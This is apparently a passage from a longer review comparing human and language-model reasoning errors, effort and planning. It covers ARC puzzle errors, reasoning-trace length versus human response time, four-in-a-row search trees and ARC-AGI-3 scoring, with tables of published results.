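In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to the grid puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The human answers came from over 1,700 people. The model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each of these four configurations attempted 400 puzzles ten times.

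For each wrong answer, the researchers tried to find a short computer program that produces it. They showed a language model the wrong answer and a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and the model proposed changes to a few lines of the program. The researchers ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two cells that differed in larger grids. For example, if the right rule was to colour the least common shape red, an altered program might colour the rightmost shape red, which fits two of the three examples in that puzzle.

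This worked for about half of the human errors and 52% to 63% of the model errors, after the researchers removed near misses and copied grids. The findings therefore describe mistakes close to the right rule. Errors that add something to the rule are probably underrepresented, because the changes could replace lines but not add them.

Both people and models oversimplified. On the puzzles with handwritten solutions, the programs that matched people's errors were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method favours shorter programs, so the researchers also applied it to correct answers, where it shortened programs by only 5%. Models' errors also matched shorter programs, and the difference was larger for less accurate configurations. Programs for Qwen's errors were 12% shorter than those for correct answers, and programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low effort were 29% shorter.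 People and models also often settled on rules that fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to base the answer on the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency.

LeGris and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell human errors from model errors. They described each program by how many times it used each of 160 basic operations, compared with the correct program. They trained three kinds of classifier on these counts and tested them on puzzles left out of training, using 144 human and 667 model errors. They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier, given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, rates the model's as more likely to come from a model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

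| Errors compared with people's | Accuracy on the puzzles | AUC across classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All four configurations | – | 0.65–0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 0.74–0.77 |

People got 60% right at the first attempt. The errors of the two configurations that beat them were hard to distinguish from human ones. The paper describes these results as not reliably above chance, although for one of the classifiers the intervals for both configurations lie just above 0.5, starting at 0.52 and 0.51. These results do not establish that better models make more humanlike errors, because better models also make fewer errors, which left only 197 training examples from Qwen, compared with 991 from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. The supplement also warns against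 attributing the differences to accuracy alone.

Many weak cues together distinguished model errors from human errors. Programs for model errors contained an added arithmetic step more often (10% to 16%) than programs for human errors did (about 5%). Leaving out a single drawing or colouring step was more common in programs for human errors (about 12%, against 2% to 9% for models).

People and models made similar kinds of errors but tended to make them on different puzzles. Across puzzles, human success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model configuration, while the configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because three of the four configurations are the same model at different settings, and chance variation in the human success rates would lower their correlation with any other set of rates. Still, an evaluator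 who looked only at the kinds of error would have judged these models much more humanlike than one who looked at which puzzles they failed.

### One-word changes in everyday reasoning

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, soup is on the stove, someone turns the stove on, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models got this right. When the soup was on the table, so it would cool, both often got it wrong. Both also did worse when asked whether a painting is north or south of someone who turns around than when asked the same question about a city.

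People got 71% of the questions right overall. A second group of 70 people saw some questions again later in the test and tended to repeat their mistakes (r = 0.60 between first and second attempts), so the errors weren't just lapses of attention.

The scenarios fell into 11 categories, each with two question formats. Across these 22 combinations, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model Gemma-4-12b preferred the right answer. Gemma-4-12b matched people more closely than any other model did, so this figure overstates the typical agreement. Within categories, the match was only moderate. Gemma-4-12b was right just 61% of the time.

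DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) were more accurate than people but matched their pattern of difficulty less well. Some of this weaker match may come from the same statistical effect that limits κ, because a model that rarely fails has fewer failures to compare with people's. The rest could be a real difference in which problems are hard for these models. Testing them on harder scenarios, where their accuracy falls to about 70%, would help separate the two explanations.

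### Response time and length of reasoning

If two solvers both get a problem right, success rates can't show whether they found it equally hard. Psychologists use response time to measure difficulty, and the nearest equivalent for a reasoning model is the number of tokens in its reasoning trace.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) found that problems on which DeepSeek-R1 produced longer reasoning traces also tended to take people longer to answer. An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published study covered seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and grid puzzles. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation averaged 0.57 between problems within a task and was 0.97 between tasks. MIT News reported that the kinds of problems that need the most processing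 from models are "the very same problems" that people need time for. That fairly describes the differences between tasks, but within a task, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between problems.

Correlations between tasks also use very few data points. Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two GPT-OSS models on six tasks and got a correlation of about 0.89. With six task averages, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.99.

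In Arthur's study of abductive reasoning, people took longer on items with more to read (r = 0.67), and the extra text might also lengthen a model's trace for reasons unrelated to reasoning. With item length held constant, trace length still correlated with people's response time, at between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, though the difference could be due to chance. Averaging 25 runs per item raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, so evaluators who run a model only once will tend to underestimate the match.

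*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) has the strongest design of these studies because it set the difficulty in advance. 1,854 people and six models chose which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. The choice was harder when both posts contained the same slur. In those cases, people took 31% longer and the models wrote traces 51% to 306% longer. Response time and trace length correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but their averages for each combination of slurs correlated at 0.85 to 0.93. Grouping removes noise, as it does with success rates, so a correlation from grouped data can't be compared with one from single decisions or problems.

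The match isn't universal. Chen, Loca and colleagues compared the number of reasoning tokens models used with people's response times in experiments on invented words, which have no right answers and depend on intuition. The eight correlations, one for each combination of two models, two prompts and two experiments, ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest was significant. If the eight tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. But each correlation used only 50 items, and a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance in just over half of samples that small. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong general match, but weak evidence against a modest one.

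#### Does more reasoning effort change the match?

Hu and Wang also tested whether the match depends on how much a model reasons. They ran both GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort, and the average correlation with human response times hardly changed. They take this to suggest that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems. However, the effort setting barely changed trace length on most tasks, and Hu and Wang state in their method that an unchanged correlation is uninformative in that case. On the grid puzzles, changing the setting raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 25% to 72%, so harder problems might provide a real test.

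The arithmetic results are more useful. In 47 of 48 comparisons, traces were longer for subtraction than for addition, for three numbers than for two, and for problems that required carrying than for those that didn't. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the problems used digits but not when they used words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A model that wrote more whenever the question was longer would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

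#### Why a correlation may reflect difficulty alone

*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) objects that these correlations don't show a common cause. De Varda and colleagues reply that they claim a similarity in how much effort problems take, not in the steps used to solve them.

Any two solvers that work step by step will take longer on problems with more steps, so a correlation between a person's time and a model's token count may reflect only the structure of the problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a person who uses the recursive method and takes five seconds per move needs 35 seconds for three disks and about 21 minutes for eight. A model that uses the alternating rule and writes ten tokens per move needs 70 tokens for three disks and 2,550 for eight. Time and tokens correlate perfectly across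 all sizes, but only because both are proportional to the number of moves.

Trace length is also an imperfect measure of effort. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that longer traces went with lower accuracy on difficult maths and science questions, with an average correlation of −0.59. They suggest that long traces can indicate redundant or misguided reasoning. But they grouped answers by length, apparently without separating easy questions from hard ones, so the correlation may arise partly because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. Traces can also become shorter on the hardest puzzles, as they did in the tests by Shojaee and colleagues.

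A better test for planning would use matched Tower of London problems, as in the test grid above. The problems would take the same number of moves to solve and have equally long descriptions, but differ in search depth or in the number of goal-subgoal conflicts. If people take longer on the deeper problems and the model writes longer traces for them, the number of moves and the reading time can't explain the match. The evaluator should analyse solved and failed problems separately, because a short time may mean that the problem was easy or that the solver gave up.

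People should also plan the whole solution before they start, because the time before the first move doesn't include any planning they do later. The quick first moves in the Delis–Kaplan norms suggest that, under ordinary instructions, people do much of their planning after they start. If so, the evaluator can compare the time people take over each move with the number of tokens a model writes before each move. People who solve the Tower of Hanoi with the recursive method should pause for a long time before moves that require new subgoals. A model that writes more tokens before those same moves would resemble people much more closely than one whose total token count only grows with the number of disks.

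## Finding out whether similar errors have the same cause

A person and a model might fail the same puzzles, make the same detours and slow down before the same moves, yet use different methods. To detect this, an evaluator needs a test in which different methods lead to different moves. Such a test is fairly easy to design for the Tower of Hanoi, because psychologists know the main methods. It is harder to design one for the board game four-in-a-row, where researchers have tried to infer how people and language models choose their moves.

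### Different methods for the Tower of Hanoi

In 1975, Herbert Simon described four classes of strategy for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Goldwater's *Models of Problem Solving* (2010) lists one that breaks the problem into smaller towers, two that respond to how the board looks, and one that is rote learning.

Simon called the recursive method goal recursion. He argued that people who use it don't need to keep checking the disks, as long as they remember which goals remain (Welsh and Huizinga, 2005, *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task*). People who use a perceptual strategy look for the largest disk that is out of place and move whatever blocks it, sometimes guessing between two legal moves. They can see the position on the board, but they may still have to work out several moves in their heads. A 2001 computer model that used this strategy needed a lot of working memory for longer problems.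 Someone who has learned the moves by rote has to remember only the list and their place in it.

All of these methods can produce the same seven moves for three disks, but an evaluator can tell them apart by changing the position partway through. After three correct moves, disk 3 is on peg A, disks 1 and 2 are on B, and C is empty. Suppose the evaluator then moves disk 1 to C while the solver looks away. The table shows the solver's next move under each method, including the alternating rule described earlier.

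| Method | Next move |
|---|---|
| Goal recursion without checking the board | Tries to move disk 3 to C, which is illegal |
| Rote learning | Tries to move disk 3 to C, which is illegal |
| Perceptual strategy | Moves disk 1 back to B |
| Alternating rule | Moves disk 2 to A |

Moving disk 1 back to B is the least informative response, because people using goal recursion may also look at the board and notice the change. Adding a fourth disk distinguishes goal recursion from rote learning, since someone who knows only the seven-move list can't solve the larger puzzle. If a language model receives the new position after each move, the evaluator can make the same change in the prompt.

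Hiding the board should also hurt perceptual strategies more than goal recursion, but it may change the method people use. Fansher and colleagues found that solving one puzzle mentally encouraged people to use strategies similar to goal recursion on the next. Methods can also change with practice alone. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Simon analysed one person's four attempts at the five-disk puzzle. According to Goldwater, she began by avoiding moves that undid earlier ones. By the third attempt she was setting subgoals for single disks, and by the fourth for whole towers, so an average over her attempts would describe a method she never used.

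Evaluators can also ask people how they solved the puzzle. Welsh and Huizinga gave 81 students 60 four-disk problems and then asked them to explain how to solve a 15-move one. Students who described more elements of goal recursion had generally solved more problems. But they gave their explanations at the end, so some may have worked out the method only after dozens of attempts.

### Inferring how far ahead people look

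In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. Unlike in Connect Four, pieces don't drop to the bottom. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search completely.

Planning happens out of sight, so researchers usually write a program that plans in a particular way and check how well it predicts people's choices, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, explain. For four-in-a-row, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, built a program that gives each position s a score:

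V(s) = Σ wᵢ × (φᵢ(s, own) − φᵢ(s, opponent)).

Most of the features φᵢ count how often a player has a certain pattern, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty. One measures how close the player's pieces are to the centre. Each weight wᵢ is the importance of the feature φᵢ.

The program then builds a tree of possible moves by repeating these steps:

- It follows the line of play that currently looks best for both players and adds the possible next moves at its end.
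- It discards any new move that scores much worse than the best one.
- It passes the new scores back up the tree, assuming that each player will choose the move that is best for them.

After each round, the program may stop at random. It also overlooks some patterns and adds random noise to its scores, which lets it make humanlike mistakes.

The researchers chose the program settings that best predicted each person's moves. Suppose a player often rejects moves that look good at first but lose to a later reply. A program that stops searching early will predict the wrong moves for this player, so the best-fitting program will search a larger tree. The player's planning depth is the length of the best line in that tree, counted in plies.

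The fitted program predicted 41% of the moves that were not used to fit it, in a game with up to 36 squares to choose from. Its searches also correlated with people's response times (r = 0.35 on average) and with where ten players looked on the board (r = 0.54). These checks are useful because programs that plan in different ways may fit the same choices but predict different eye movements.

To study the effects of practice, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play over five sessions. The players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply overall. Estimated depth also rose over the first 100 games played by 1,000 users of a mobile app. The laboratory players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns, so attention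 seems to have mattered at least as much as depth. In another experiment, people planned more deeply when they had more time per move but played no better. Estimates from the fitted program suggest that they also overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit.

The estimates of four to six plies are higher than players' own accounts and the results of some earlier studies. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that people may plan the later moves in a line only loosely. Their program also often keeps searching when more search is unlikely to change its choice of move, and the estimated depth fell when they let it stop at that point. The estimated depth increased with practice under a range of stopping rules, so the increase is better supported than the absolute depth.

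Psychologists have long debated whether experts owe their skill mainly to search or to recognising patterns, and *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses this study as a contribution to that debate. The two explanations are compatible, since experienced players were also better at reconstructing positions from memory, and recognising patterns faster could leave them more time to search.

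People who are completely new to a game seem to look less far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* that they quickly imagine how play might go, without deep search. *Game Reasoning in Humans and Machines*, the abstract of an ICLR conference talk on this work, describes studies with over 1,000 participants and 121 board games. A program called the Intuitive Gamer, which uses this kind of shallow simulation, matched people's moves and their judgements of how fair or fun a game would be.

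This fits with search depth increasing with practice, but it is hard to reconcile with estimates of at least four plies for people who had only recently learned four-in-a-row. The random stopping rule may explain part of the gap, because it makes the estimated depth too high if people stop searching once they have decided.

### Reading search trees from a model's text

Language models often write down the moves they are considering, so researchers can examine their search more directly. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. They analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They excluded the other 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because those models did not provide full traces.

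GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move that the model had explicitly considered. For example, a trace might consider row 2, column 4, with the opponent replying at either (1,3) or (2,2), and then mention (0,3) without following it up. GPT-5 would record this as

[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]].

This tree has two candidate moves and a maximum depth of two plies. GPT-5 had instructions to leave out moves that were only implicit in the trace.

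To check the method, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. The resulting trees had the same maximum depth as GPT-5's in 98.6% of traces and were identical to them in 75%. Those that differed usually did so by a single move. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at depth one but only 84% at depth four. It also added about as many moves as it missed, so its trees were not systematically too shallow.

The models' average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, with individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. A typical trace therefore went no further than the opponent's reply. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and once Chen and colleagues took this into account, depth no longer predicted the win rate. But there were only 14 models, and those that considered more first moves also tended to look deeper, so the analysis could easily miss a real benefit of depth.

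### Which part of the tree decides the move

A model may write down a deep line of play without using it to choose a move. To test this, Chen and colleagues scored positions with a formula, h(s), that is almost the same as the one in the human study, and compared three rules for choosing a move from those scores.

The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate move:

V(s) = h(s).

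The full-tree rule uses h(s) only at the ends of branches. Everywhere else, it takes the best following position for whoever is to move:

V(s) = max V(s′) if the model is to move, or min V(s′) if the opponent is.

Here s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the tree. The discount rule also uses h(s) at the ends of branches, but elsewhere it mixes the two approaches:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max V(s′), or the same with min if the opponent is to move.

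When γ is 0, this is the myopic rule, and when γ is 1, it is the full-tree rule.

Suppose a model considers two moves and two replies to each. Move A looks better at first but has a strong reply.

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Discount value, γ = 0.5 | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 2 | 5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

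The researchers converted these values into probabilities with

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

The myopic rule gives move A a probability of 88%, the discount rule 18%, and the full-tree rule less than 1%. If the model plays A, that is evidence for the myopic rule. Repeating this comparison over many moves shows which rule predicts that model best.

The myopic rule fit better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. The myopic rule alone predicted the move correctly 1,236 times, and the full-tree rule alone did so 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In the human study, by contrast, the program predicted people's moves better with tree search than without it.

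A myopic player can still take its opponent into account, because h(s) includes the threats the opponent already has on the board. Models that gave these threats more weight won more games. For models that considered only a few moves, the set of moves they considered was a strong predictor of their choice, so much of the decision was made when the model first suggested those moves.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a rule that ignores deeper positions entirely best explains the models' choices. Their check with a more general set of patterns suggests that this may not hold for every model. The best γ was zero for ten models, but 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, 0.21 for the same model at high effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. In the example above, B is the better choice for any γ over 0.29.

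The comparison may also be biased against the full-tree rule. A position usually looks worse after the opponent's best reply than before it, so the full-tree rule tends to lower the value of moves whose replies the model wrote out, compared with moves it mentioned only in passing. If models examine their favourite moves most thoroughly, the rule will penalise the moves they go on to choose. The researchers showed with simulated choices that they could tell the two rules apart for 12 of the 13 models. But the simulated players had no tendency to examine their favourite moves more, so this check couldn't reveal the bias.

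### Deleting parts of a reasoning trace

A rule that predicts a model's moves doesn't show which text caused them. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph as reading the board, analysing a move, announcing the final decision or making a general comment. The researchers then removed selected paragraphs, gave each model its shortened trace and made it choose a move without further reasoning. The table gives the range across the three models.

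| Text removed | Moves changed, chosen branch | Moves changed, largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the first move restored | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs restored too | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

Removing only the final decision from the trace changed at most 2.1% of moves, so the models weren't just copying their last sentence. Removing the analysis of the chosen move had a much larger effect than removing the analysis of a rejected move, which is good evidence that the text influences the choice. Even without the analysis of the chosen move, the models made the same move 40% to 68% of the time. They could often arrive at it again from the board and the rest of the trace.

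Restoring the paragraphs about the first move brought back most of the original choices, and restoring deeper text added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that looking further ahead has a negligible effect on the choice. But the restored paragraphs could include verdicts such as "this move looks strong", which the model may have reached by looking several moves ahead. The experiment shows that a model rarely needs to reread the deeper lines when it makes its final choice, but those lines may still have influenced the verdict.

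A stricter test would alter the model's reasoning before it judges a move. The evaluator could stop the trace after a deep line, edit the line so that a winning move appears to lose, and let the model continue. If the model doesn't notice the edit and its opinion of the move stays the same, the deeper line probably has little influence on that opinion. An equivalent test for people would be to suggest a false reply to the move while they are thinking aloud.

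### Do models really look less far ahead than people?

The gap between the models' 1.78 plies and people's four to six is hard to interpret because the two were measured differently, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The models' figure includes only moves they wrote down, while people's comes from a program fitted to the moves they played. People's trees might also look shallow if they were based on what people said, since the players' own accounts suggested less depth than the program did.

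Spoken reports can also miss real differences between people. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, he found no differences between stronger and weaker players. Later experiments showed that time pressure and counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts did rely more on search.

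A fairer comparison would use both methods on both groups. Evaluators could record people thinking aloud, extract trees from the transcripts and test the same three rules. They could also fit the human search program to the models' moves without looking at the traces. If both methods showed that people plan deeper, the conclusion would no longer depend on how much each group says or writes.

The results also cover only one game and mostly models released in 2025, not including that year's leading closed models. Newer models may make better use of the lines they write.

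A beginner and a model can make the same losing move for different reasons. The beginner may never have considered the simple reply that beats it, while the model may have written that reply down and made the move anyway. In that case, the beginner needs to look further ahead, and the model needs to use what it has already found. An evaluator can check whether the model wrote down the reply by reading its trace.

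Ignoring deeper positions might be sensible if a model often gets them wrong, as Chen and colleagues suggest. A program could test this by reconstructing each imagined position and checking whether the model described it correctly. If the descriptions become less accurate with depth, the underlying problem may be that the model has trouble keeping track of the board.

### Plans that models don't write down

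A model may also plan without writing anything about it. Researchers can sometimes predict a model's later words from its internal activity, but that isn't enough to show that it planned them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future output would be easy to predict, though the task requires no planning.

They use a stricter definition of latent planning, in which a representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. In the earlier "accountant" example, the word that prepares for it is "an".

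To test for a causal link, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to a particular concept. Switching off the features for the planned word made models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. When models had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times as strong greatly improved their results, but strengthening random features did not.

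The same wrong word had different causes in models of different sizes. When models with 4 or 8 billion parameters wrongly wrote "a", far fewer of these features were active than when they succeeded. Smaller models seldom had any of them active. An evaluator who saw only the output would record the same error for all these models, but the larger ones had part of the necessary mechanism and didn't use it reliably.

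When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original wording did. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found a fuller plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyming word and the text before it.

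Planning for one word is much simpler than comparing moves and replies, so these results don't show how a model plays four-in-a-row. But researchers could use the same method to study the game, by looking for a representation of the opponent's expected reply, changing it and seeing whether the model chooses a different move.

Evidence from the human brain is mostly less direct than evidence from language models. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe recordings in which brain activity seems to represent future states one after another, in one case at about 800 milliseconds per state. Researchers have linked such activity to people's decisions, but they can't replace one imagined move with another as they can in a language model.

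### Evidence for a shared cause

An evaluator who claims that people and a model fail for the same reason needs evidence that rules out other explanations.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar success rates and errors | The two solvers behave alike on these problems | Whether they use different methods |
| A program that predicts their moves | The proposed method fits better than the alternatives tested | Methods that nobody tested |
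| Thinking aloud or a reasoning trace | The solver mentioned certain moves | Whether those moves affected the choice |
| Changes to the puzzle or its conditions | The solver depends on what the evaluator changed | How the solver uses it |
| Changes to the reasoning trace | The text affects the choice | Planning that isn't in the text |
| Changes inside the network | A particular representation affects the output | Whether people have a similar mechanism |

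Changing the puzzle is especially useful because an evaluator can make the same change for people and models. Before the test, the evaluator should write down what result to expect under each possible cause, because a result expected under all of them can't help choose between them.

In four-in-a-row, the evaluator could collect positions in which the most attractive move loses to a particular reply. People and models would first choose a move without help. In a second set of similar positions, the evaluator would show them the opponent's winning reply before they choose. Those who had failed because they overlooked the reply should improve greatly. Those who still choose the losing move must have another problem, such as misjudging the position after the reply or failing to use the information. If people improve and the model doesn't, their failures had different causes, even if both chose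 the same losing moves at first.

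## A full comparison: ARC-AGI-3

An evaluator can try all the steps described so far on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games without instructions. Players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. Few benchmarks have such a large human study, or public recordings of both people and models. The best models' scores also rose unusually fast, from below 1% in spring 2026 to 100% in November.

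### The games and the players

Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules that earlier ones introduced. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn by pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reactions don't help. In one level of the game ls20, the player carries a symbol and must make it match a target before running out of energy. Touching markers changes the symbol, and one of the markers moves.

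The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the private games are significantly harder for both people and AI.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, and staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The technical report gives a total of 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

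People and models got the same short prompt and the same list of available actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. These conditions were closer to equal than those in most of the studies above. But people saw a picture, while models often receive the grid as 4,096 numbers. People also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, which a model can do only if its harness allows it.

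### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking, tool calls and other steps that don't change the game don't count as actions.

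Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k, the game score is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + k × Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

A model that completes four of five levels therefore can't score above 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it uses. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the human baseline, but switched to the median because a lucky player could set a baseline that others couldn't reach by reasoning well. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong one ruled out the shortest solution. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for each level from 100% to 115%, because a player who was far ahead on every level but one could still score below 100% overall.

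ARC Prize says these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, but the best models scored below 1% at the time. The baseline matters much more for a model that finishes games. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, a model that takes 15 scores 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

A model can score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level, because the higher cap lets it score up to 115% on a level. It gets that maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. If it does so on the first five levels of a six-level game, it can take 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. ARC Prize's statement that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the median on every level is therefore slightly wrong.

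Official tests also stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report describes the effect as negligible, since a model that needs more actions than that would score at most 4% on the level. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on level two can't attempt any later level. People had a time limit but no limit on actions.

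### "100% solvable by humans"

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans". This means that at least two participants completed every level of each game. It doesn't mean that a typical person can complete all the games, or even most of them. The table shows some of the 25 public games.

| Game | Attempts | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
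| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

In 15 of the 25 games, most people failed to finish. The unusually large number of attempts at lp85 hardly affects the overall result, since the average is 45% when each game is weighted equally.

A game can also easily pass the two-person rule by luck. If only one adult in ten can finish a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will finish it. Developers revised games that failed, which gave those games more chances to pass.

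The 42% could underestimate what people can do. The median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit, perhaps because they could earn another $5 more easily on the next game. In bp35, four of the people who didn't finish had completed eight of the nine levels. But ARC Prize excluded participants who rushed through games with little effort, and it didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer. Both exclusions probably raised the completion rate.

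These failures don't affect the human baseline, because the median includes only people who completed the level in question. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the result of the slower of the two in the middle. Only two of the 14 players completed the last level of bp35, so the baseline there is the slower player's result.

The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, who is better than a typical participant. For the five public games that had exactly ten attempts each, ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. By the formula above, those players would have averaged 67% if they had matched the baseline on every level they completed. Their real average was probably lower, since about half of those who complete a level need more actions than the median. A model that scores 70% could therefore be better than the average participant, even though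 the scale puts human performance at 100%.

In another respect, the baseline may be too easy, because the $5 bonus rewarded people for completing a game, not for using fewer actions. They might have experimented less if money had been at stake for every action.

### How the spring models failed

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.5%. Two models released soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings. Researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

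Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it could help them win. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had seen both effects by its sixth action, but it never combined them.

The models also mistook games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

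Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept relying on that assumption and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often thought of the right idea but failed to commit to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that the objects moved as mirror images, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The scores of 0.43% and 0.18% don't show this difference. The comparison is a bit uneven because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate setup that encouraged it to explain itself. The analysis also gives no counts of these failures and doesn't compare the models with people.

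Few of these failures are planning errors. A model that has misunderstood a rule may still choose a good plan for the rules it inferred. None of the eight error types listed earlier covers this, so an evaluator who uses them on unfamiliar games should add one for misunderstood rules. A score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence about a model's planning, because the model may never have identified the goal.

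### From below 1% to 100%

The next table shows the official scores. It combines ARC Prize's *Results* with Faisal's (2026) standard-harness figures for the newest models, from *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Result from | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
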